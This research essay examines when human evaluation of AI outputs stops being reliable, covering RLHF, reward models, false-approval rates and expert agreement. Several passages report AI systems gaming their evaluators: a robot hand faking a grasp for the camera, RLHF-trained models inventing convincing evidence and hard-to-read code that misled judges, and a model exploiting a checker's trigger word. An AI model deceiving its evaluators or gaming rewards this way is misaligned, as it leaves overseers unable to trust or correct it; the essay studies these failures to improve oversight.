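# Stating in advance when human evaluation of AI outputs will stop working

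## How human judgment is used to train and check AI systems

Human evaluation in AI development means a person judging whether an AI system's output is correct, good or safe. Developers use these judgments to train the system to produce more of what people approve of, and to decide whether to trust the finished system. They rely on people because nobody can write down a formula for a useful summary or sound advice, but most people can tell a good one from a bad one when they see it. This gets harder as outputs become longer and require more expertise to judge, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human evaluator as "fast becoming the weak link".

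### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known way of training on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that later tries earn higher rewards. In RLHF, the reward comes indirectly from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern form on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward for all of the system's behavior.

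Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to GPT-3, a model that continues a text by predicting the next word. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each prompt (a user's request), a contractor then ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which yielded six to 36 pairwise comparisons.

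The team next fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between its numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of pairwise contests into scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

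Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores the reward model gives the two answers, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players giving the odds of a win.

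To fit the scores, the developer computes a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, for every recorded comparison, where $r_c$ is the reward model's score for the answer the person chose and $r_r$ is its score for the one they rejected. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them in the wrong order. A gap of 1 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 1.31. The algorithm then adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. The calculation includes no measure of truth or quality, so the fitted scores are the ones that best predict which answers people pick.

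In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores. The core of the quantity that Ouyang and colleagues maximised, averaged over many prompts, is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r(x,y)$ its reward. The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the model in training, $\pi$, with how likely it was under the model at the start, $\pi_0$. The second term is a penalty for drifting, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It is there because the reward model is only an estimate from a limited sample, and a language model that moves far enough from that sample will start to produce answers that score well for bad reasons.

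Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step, which needed no human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. That figure measures whether raters share a standard, which may have little to do with whether an answer is right.

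The project's team at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. Partway through the work, the team found that contractors could not judge this, because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violent content.

### What stands in for human ratings in 2026

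RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Companies keep much of their current practice secret, but textbooks, papers and job advertisements show the outline. Companies now use feedback from other AI models, automatic tests and written rubrics for some work that human raters used to do.

AI feedback is the most direct substitute, since a model makes the comparison that a contractor would have made. It is also much cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars a prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. Anthropic's constitutional AI, which the company uses in training its Claude models, is the earliest documented large-scale case. People write a list of principles, a model chooses whichever of two answers better fits a principle from the list, and training proceeds as in RLHF. This shifts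 human work from judging individual answers to writing the list, though people still judge some answers. Lambert cites work in which the best results came from sending most items to an AI judge and those hardest to rate to people.

Mathematics and programming allow better checks because a short program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run the code to see whether it works, without relying on anyone's opinion. People still choose the tests, and a pass covers only what the tests cover. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that rewards for outcomes miss faulty reasoning that happens to end in a correct result. The larger problem is that most work, such as financial analysis, has no test that lets a program certify its quality.

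For that kind of work, developers have turned to rubrics, which Chen and colleagues define as explicit sets of criteria that break a judgment of quality into parts a grader can check separately. Lambert gives an example for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the answer names exactly five, which is easy to check, and another is that the selection is thoughtful, which is much harder to judge. Usually a model marks each criterion yes or no, and a weighted sum turns the marks into a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which an answer earns the weight of every desirable property it has and every undesirable one it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of all the weights. If two desirable properties have weights 5 and 3 and one error has weight 2, an answer that has the first property,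 lacks the second and avoids the error scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. The score depends on the model's opinion about each criterion and on which criteria someone thought to include.

The person supplying the judgment is often an expert paid by the hour. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature on the trade, follows a worker on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample requests, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Nobody told the worker whose AI the material would train, or for what purpose.

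People also have to establish that an automatic grader can be trusted. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to buy a fixed amount of expert grading, distil it into a rubric that a model can apply, and check the rubric against the experts' ranking before using it as a reward. The rubric then applies the experts' judgment at scale, including their mistakes. If the experts ranked a persuasive wrong answer first, a rubric that also ranks it first passes the check.

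The last stage is deciding whether to release a model. Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and try to get past its safeguards, and some plan to assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. Someone has to read those results and approve the release or hold it back. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test was poor, and the reader can't tell which from the score alone. More generally, Shi and colleagues write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

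### Why failure can be silent

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the episode and the fix, which was to add thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth. The fix was easy once someone had noticed the problem, but until then the mistaken approvals looked the same as correct ones.

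The Bradley–Terry formula shows how the same thing can happen with text. Suppose raters compare correct answers with subtly wrong ones, and the correct answer wins a share $p$ of the comparisons. With other features equal, the correct answer's lead in score under a well-fitted reward model is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When raters pick the correct answer nine times in ten, the lead is 2.2. When they can no longer tell the answers apart and $p$ falls to one half, the lead is zero and training no longer favours correctness. Raters must still choose, so they rely on what they can see, and length or a confident tone may then determine the whole reward. If the wrong answers are more persuasive and $p$ drops to 0.4, the lead is −0.4 and training makes wrong answers more likely.

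As human ratings become less reliable, the usual measurements can't reveal the problem, because they all use the raters' judgments as the standard. Ratings still arrive at the usual rate. The reward model may predict them as well as ever, since a shared taste for confident prose is easy to predict. Contractors who compare the new model with the old one will still tend to prefer the new one.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors cancel out over enough comparisons, but errors that raters share do not, and a larger dataset only entrenches them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. That seems fair for ordinary requests, but it assumes that people can do the task they are given.

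Over-optimisation is a related problem in which training optimises so hard against an imperfect reward model that the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. Lambert's examples include answers that repeat rare words because the reward model happens to favour them. Anyone reading such an answer can tell at once that it is bad. Flaws are harder to catch when raters are at the limit of what they can judge, because they can read a flawed answer and find nothing wrong. The developer then needs another way to check it.

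Some failures are obvious, as when bad code crashes or users complain. Raters also sometimes know that they can't judge an output. Christiano's contractors could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and Ouyang's had instructions to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Christiano and colleagues left the incomparable pairs out of the training data, which was sensible for training. A developer who wants early warning should count such cases, because a rising count is easy to notice. But the count covers only the difficulty that raters feel, so it would miss cases like the robot hand, whose evaluators felt no difficulty.

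### Scalable oversight and safety plans

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, usually with AI help. One model might point out flaws in another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to handling a large number of inputs (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). However, in tests by Shi and colleagues, assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

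The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which was mainly concerned with the time evaluation takes. One of its examples is an office-cleaning robot. The right measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that check may learn to hide the mess, though a person with enough time would still judge its work correctly. By July 2023 the concern had shifted to systems that people could not reliably evaluate even with more time. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team with a four-year deadline, stated that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us"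 and concluded that techniques such as RLHF would not scale to such systems.

A safety plan is a developer's published account of how it will keep increasingly capable systems safe. It includes the company's safety framework, which ties particular test results to particular precautions. These frameworks commonly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer expects a new danger and commits to a response. To make a threshold usable, the developer links it to a score on a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for abilities that criminals could misuse. The developer also forecasts when a model will reach that score, so that the precautions are ready in time.

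A threshold of that kind is based on what an AI system can do. The 2023 statement implies a second kind, based on what people can no longer check, but "much smarter than us" doesn't specify a task or a test score, so nobody could use it to decide when a precaution should start. Should a safety plan state in advance the tasks and the level of AI capability at which its authors expect human judgment to fail, and how could they find that point before their systems pass it?

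## Defining failure so that it can be measured

Nobody can check a claim that human evaluation "stops working" until it specifies a task, an evaluator, a time budget and a number. A programmer who reliably finds the bug in a 20-line script may miss it in a 20,000-line system, and a student may miss what a security engineer sees at once. A person with AI help counts as a different evaluator from the same person without it. Time matters too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage. About 40% of their verdicts were wrong, on questions that other readers had already settled without a time limit.

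Evaluators have to meet a numerical standard. Without one, "stops working" could mean anything from occasional mistakes to verdicts no better than chance.

### Two approval rates

Suppose evaluators approve or reject each output. They can reject good outputs or approve bad ones, so describing their accuracy takes two rates. The true approval rate, $s$, is the share of good outputs they approve, and the false approval rate, $f$, is the share of bad outputs they approve. Measuring either rate requires a reference answer for each output, meaning a verdict known independently of the evaluators under test. The share of outputs that are good, $p$, depends only on the AI system, while $s$ and $f$ depend on both the evaluators and the system.

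*EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for experts who checked an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The experts objected to 10% of the correct outputs and caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, so $s$ was about 0.90 and $f$ about 0.56. A high $s$ is not enough by itself, because evaluators who approved everything would score 1.0 on it.

Of all outputs, a share $ps$ is good and approved, and a share $(1-p)f$ is bad and approved. The share of approved outputs that are good is therefore

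$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

This measure can fall while the AI system improves. In an invented example, the better model makes half as many mistakes as the earlier one, but its mistakes are harder to see.

| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are good, $p$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True approval rate, $s$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False approval rate, $f$ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Good outputs approved, per 1,000 | 540 | 720 |
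| Bad outputs approved, per 1,000 | 80 | 140 |
| Share of all outputs approved | 62% | 86% |
| Share of approved outputs that are good | 87% | 84% |
| $s - f$ | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With the better model, bad outputs fall from 400 per thousand to 200, but the number of bad outputs that evaluators approve rises from 80 to 140. Approval also becomes weaker evidence of quality. It raised the share of good work from 60% to 87% with the old model, but raises it only from 80% to 84% with the better one. A developer without reference answers would see only the overall approval rate rise from 62% to 86%, which looks like a clear improvement.

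The last two rows measure different things, so one can change while the other stays the same. For the better model, $f$ could rise to 0.53 before approved work became worse than the earlier model's. By then $s-f$ would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.37. A developer who tracked only the quality of approved work would see no change, although the verdicts had lost almost half their value for training.

### What approval tells the training process

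If an approved output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, good outputs earn $s$ on average and bad ones earn $f$. The difference $s-f$ is worth tracking because it is the only signal available for training, like the correct answer's lead in score under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out its effect on a common training algorithm, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the simplest case, where every answer is either good or bad, their equation for the share of good answers comes to

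$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{s-f}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which equals $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ when evaluators approve a share $a$ of outputs. Everything except $s-f$ is positive, so the sign of $s-f$ determines whether the model gets better or worse. The team then used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when the index was above zero and fell when it was below. According to the equation, the better model in the invented example would improve about 35% as fast as it would if $f$ had stayed at 0.2.

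In this theory any positive value is enough, because errors change only the speed of learning. In practice, training can fail even when the value is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly from automatic checkers of mathematics and code. In one study, a model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, which corresponds to an $s-f$ of 0.4. At equal values of the index, wrongly approving bad work also did more damage than wrongly rejecting good work.

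A bigger difficulty is that $s$ and $f$ are averages, and training can push a model toward the cases where the checker is weakest. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly approved answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but those that a model can learn to trigger can ruin it, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start of training and again at the end.

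Most of these results concern software, and human raters are less uniform than a program. But a weakness that raters share, such as a preference for confident prose, would work much like the magic word. A developer should treat an $s-f$ well above zero as a minimum requirement.

### Three kinds of failure

Loss of the training signal is the failure that $s-f$ detects. Evaluation can also fail in two ways that this number may miss.

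One is approval of rare but dangerous errors. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a dangerous flaw, and evaluators approve 95% of the safe outputs and half of the dangerous ones. Then $s-f$ is 0.45 and 99.95% of approved work is safe, but over a million outputs evaluators would approve 500 dangerous ones. The relevant measure here is expected harm, the number of outputs times $(1-p)f$ times the harm from one such error. If that harm is severe enough, $f$ must be very low, regardless of the quality of the other 999 outputs in each thousand.

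People also tend to get worse at spotting things as those things become rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews studies of visual search in which people missed targets far more often when targets were rare. Trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the same effect. Reviewing AI outputs differs from searching an X-ray, but a test in which half the items are bad could still make $f$ look much lower than it is in daily work.

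The other failure is losing the ability to compare two models. The share of outputs that evaluators approve is $a = f + p(s-f)$, where $p$ is the share of outputs that are good, $s$ is the share of good outputs they approve, and $f$ is the share of bad outputs they approve. Suppose $p$ differs by five percentage points between two models, while $s$ and $f$ are the same for both. The approval rates then differ by 3.5 points when $s-f$ is 0.7 and by one point when it is 0.2. Detecting the smaller difference as reliably would take about eight times as many judgments.

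Collecting more judgments does not help if $f$ differs between the models. If one model has $p=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, another has $p=0.7$ and $f=0.7$, and $s$ is 0.9 for both, evaluators approve 76% of the first model's outputs and 84% of the second's. They prefer the worse model, and a larger sample would make the developer more certain that the worse model is better.

### Why high agreement can hide costly mistakes

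Developers often summarise an evaluator's quality in one figure, such as the share of verdicts that match an expert's or the correlation between two sets of scores. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, illustrates the danger of such figures with John Finley's experimental tornado forecasts of 1884, which were right 96.6% of the time. A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. The same problem arises with the better model in the invented example, where evaluators are right about 78% of outputs and someone who approved everything without reading it would be right about 80%.

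Viola asks how much a developer can lose by relying on an evaluator's scores to choose between systems. He measures the loss as regret, the real success rate given up compared with the best available choice. In one small example, three candidate systems attempt three tasks, and two evaluators' scores both correlate at about 0.954 with the true results. A developer who used the first evaluator to pick a system for each task would lose 6.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points using the second.

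This is partly because evaluators can raise their correlation by knowing which tasks are hard, which doesn't help them choose between systems on the same task. The correlation also gives little weight to small errors. When two systems' success rates differ by $g$, choosing the worse one lowers the developer's success rate by $g$ but adds only about $g^2$ to the squared error on which the correlation depends. An evaluator can therefore make many small mistakes and still have a high correlation.

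Ranking the candidates correctly on every task is not enough either. A third evaluator in Viola's example does this and still gives the highest average score to the worst system, at a loss of 20 points. This happens when an evaluator exaggerates the differences on some tasks and shrinks them on others. Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, while system B succeeds 60% on both. A is better overall. An evaluator who gives A 76 and B 75 on the first task, and A 30 and B 70 on the second, ranks them correctly on both tasks but gives B the higher average.

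The problem grows with the number of candidates. Viola proves that, with $K$ candidates, a correlation $r$ leaves every size of loss possible when choosing a system for each task, unless $1-r^2$ is less than $2.92/K$. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing once there are fifteen candidates. In four large collections of published results, covering translation metrics and reward models among other things, 766 of 798 correlations were too low to guarantee anything.

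These are worst cases, and real evaluators usually do much better. For WorldGym, a learned simulator for testing robots, the correlation allowed a loss of almost 45 points, but the actual loss was about one point. Viola's data also include no human reviewers of AI work, only simulators, automatic metrics and AI judges. But the mathematics requires only a table of scores and a table of true results, so it applies to human evaluators too. Viola advises publishing both tables and stating which decision the evaluator was validated for. A statement about the limit of human evaluation also needs to name the decision, because evaluators who are good enough to train a model may not be good enough to choose which of two models to release.

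### Does the false approval rate rise as models improve?

The invented example assumed that $f$ rises as models get better. The best-known evidence for this from human evaluators is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used models far weaker than those of 2026. They used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

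The team hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program, and could write tests and run the code. Each task used 250 questions, and nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from before or after RLHF. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The false approval rate, calculated on questions that both versions got wrong, rose in all three set-ups.

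| Task and source of reward | $f$ before RLHF | $f$ after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

About half the answers were correct in the set-up with the general reward model. When $p$ is one half, $s-f$ equals one minus twice the share of wrong verdicts, so it fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04, where approval carried almost no information about whether an answer was right.

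The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In a later ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not tell whether it was true. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. When a model cannot find the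 right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to persuade.

When the critics repaired these faults, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower correctness. Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, since real evaluators also lack the time to read everything. That is true of many evaluators, but their paper had not mentioned it. The critics repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

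The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and it means the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a well-built training process would do. But it doesn't undermine the measurements of the human evaluators. The same kind of people, with the same time limits, approved 41% of one model's wrong answers and 65% of another's, so a developer can't measure $f$ once and reuse the figure for the next model.

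Other studies support this, though none shows how fast $f$ rises. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test of marketplace conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and weasel words. The study did not measure how many of the misleading statements a careful reader would have caught.

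In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well people caught errors made by several families of language models, up to GPT-4. Newer models refused fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible, and people often overlooked the errors on difficult questions. The models also made some mistakes on easy questions, and people did not reliably spot those either.

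The closest match to the invented example comes from AI systems checking other AI systems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, one model rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's, so its $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Most of the checkers still recognized correct solutions at a high rate. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which was easy to notice, while strong ones carried an early mistake through a consistent argument. People who look for contradictions would presumably have the same difficulty, but the experiment did not include human checkers.

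People can also approve more errors because they have come to trust a system. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters with help from a mock AI system that drew boxes around them. As the system became more accurate, participants became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter. So $f$ can rise with $p$ even if the remaining errors are no harder to see.

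### If oversight is a matter of degree

There is a good objection to treating failure as a threshold, as all of this does. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks people put too much weight on AI actions that humans could never understand. He thinks the more important case is one where people could understand any particular action given enough time, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each. A developer has to choose how much human labour to spend per action, and that choice determines how subtle a problem reviewers can find. On this view, oversight is a trade-off between quality and labour, which scalable oversight improves, and there is no capability level at which human judgment fails.

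Shlegeris also separates volume from delay. A review process may be good but too slow to produce the number of verdicts that training needs, or it may produce enough verdicts but deliver each one too late for an AI agent that is waiting for permission to act. If larger models learn from fewer examples, a developer might sometimes do better to buy far fewer verdicts and spend more on making each one careful.

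He is right that no single capability level marks the end of human evaluation in general. But a developer can still set a standard on a continuous measure, as engineers do when they post a weight limit on a bridge that would not collapse at one exact load. The cost then becomes part of the statement. These invented figures describe reviewers of one model's code changes, with $s$ at 0.9 throughout:

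| Time per output | $f$ | $s-f$ | Hours to review 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7 | 0.2 | 167 |
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 8 hours | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8,000 |

If the standard is an $s-f$ of at least 0.5, human evaluation of this model fails with ten-minute reviews and just meets the standard with one-hour reviews. A developer with a thousand outputs a week would need 25 full-time reviewers to spend an hour on each. For a developer who can pay for only ten minutes per output, evaluation has already failed, regardless of what an expert with more time could do. The limit also depends on how long the developer can wait for a result. Eight hours is reasonable before a release decision but useless for an agent that needs an answer in a minute.

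As models improve, the values of $f$ in such a table would probably rise, and reviewers would need more time to meet the same standard. The limit for a given task is the capability level at which review takes more time than the developer has committed to it. The two views agree about the subtlest actions, since Shlegeris accepts that checking some of them would take more than a project's whole budget, and that it then makes no difference whether people could understand them with a larger one.

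Choosing 0.5 instead of 0.4 is still a judgment, and it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer who makes that choice before seeing the results will find it harder to change the standard when a new model fails to meet it.

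## Using expert disagreement to sort tasks

A standard such as an $s-f$ of at least 0.5 applies to one kind of task at a time, but a developer's models do hundreds of kinds. Measuring $s$ and $f$ takes reference answers, which are expensive and for some tasks don't exist. Measuring expert disagreement costs less because it takes only two experts judging the same output independently. It helps a developer group tasks and guess which groups will reach the limit of human evaluation first, though it can't replace the two approval rates.

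### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike proposed a scale from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts this scale. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. When a task is fuzzy, such as working out what a research paper implies, there are no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

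A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong rather than just uncertain. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until experiments and then special relativity forced them to give it up. A survey of physicists in 1880 would have found strong agreement on this mistaken belief.

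A single task can include work from more than one class. Automated testing of a model for bad behaviour looks crisp, but it involves choosing which behaviours to look for and deciding how to interpret ambiguous results.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, evaluators ask only whether a metric improved. In normal science they ask vaguer questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to persist. The skill a piece of work required doesn't affect its category. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

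Combining the two schemes sorts six tasks roughly as follows. Two of the tasks fall outside Carlsmith's domains, which cover only research.

| Task | Class | Carlsmith's domain | What could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a model's score on a fixed programming test | Crisp | Improving a metric | Running the test again |
| Prove a theorem | Crisp | Normal science | Checking each step |
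| Say whether a photograph contains a bus | Fuzzy, easy to judge | None | A second look |
| Interpret an unexpected experimental result | Fuzzy | Normal science | Another experiment |
| Reply to a user who mentions suicide | Fuzzy, possibly hard to supervise | None | What happens to the user, which evaluators rarely learn |
| Judge whether a new model is safe to release | Hard to supervise | Conceptual research | Nothing that arrives before the decision |

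The last column gives the best reason to expect different limits. Rerunning a test works as well on a strong model's program as on a weak one's, but an evaluator who can only judge arguments faces more persuasive ones from each new model. A mistaken approval may last a few months when an experiment can settle the matter, but in the last row it could last until the model is in use.

### Agreement beyond chance

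Two experts who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two experts gave the same verdict. The chance level, $p_e$, is the share on which they would have matched if each had kept the same approval rate but handed out verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. In this invented example, two experts judge 100 outputs:

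| | Second expert approves | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert approves | 70 | 10 |
| First expert rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 outputs, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each approves 80% of the outputs, so random verdicts at that rate would match with probability $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Kappa is therefore $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. If they had both approved 40 outputs and both rejected 40, with the same 20 disagreements, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

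Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a conclusion. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers checked how AI models handled Persian idioms. They agreed on 94.0% of outputs from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen3-235B being the weaker model, which made its inventions easier to spot. But kappa, the corrected measure, was 0.58 for Qwen3-235B and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement for Qwen3-235B and 47% for GPT-4.1. The paper's explanation may still be right, since kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. A developer should publish the full table of verdicts so that readers can calculate either measure.

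Many studies report how often raters agree without correcting for agreement expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how AI evaluations report reliability, lists the study by Ouyang and colleagues as one of them. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to win, that study's 73% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.46.

### What disagreement can show

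If a question has a right answer and two experts give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong. Two experts who disagree on 20% of outputs must therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be far higher, because outputs on which both are wrong count as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree with each other even though their choices would be worthless.

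The 10% minimum applies only if the experts are answering the same question and that question has a correct answer. They may instead disagree because they interpret a vague criterion differently, fill in missing facts differently, or have different tastes. For example, two lawyers may both find a contract sound but prefer different layouts.

### How far experts agree about human work

The best-known measurements come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence chaired its selection process in 2014 and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, which gives a kappa of 0.33. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

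*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, where random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1%. That gives a kappa of about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. Agreement on the best papers was much weaker after correcting for chance. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with three in common. They gave the same verdict on about 95% of all papers because most were plainly not candidates, but kappa for this decision was only 0.08.

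The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers, even though each committee was unanimous. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if its members discussed the work before voting.

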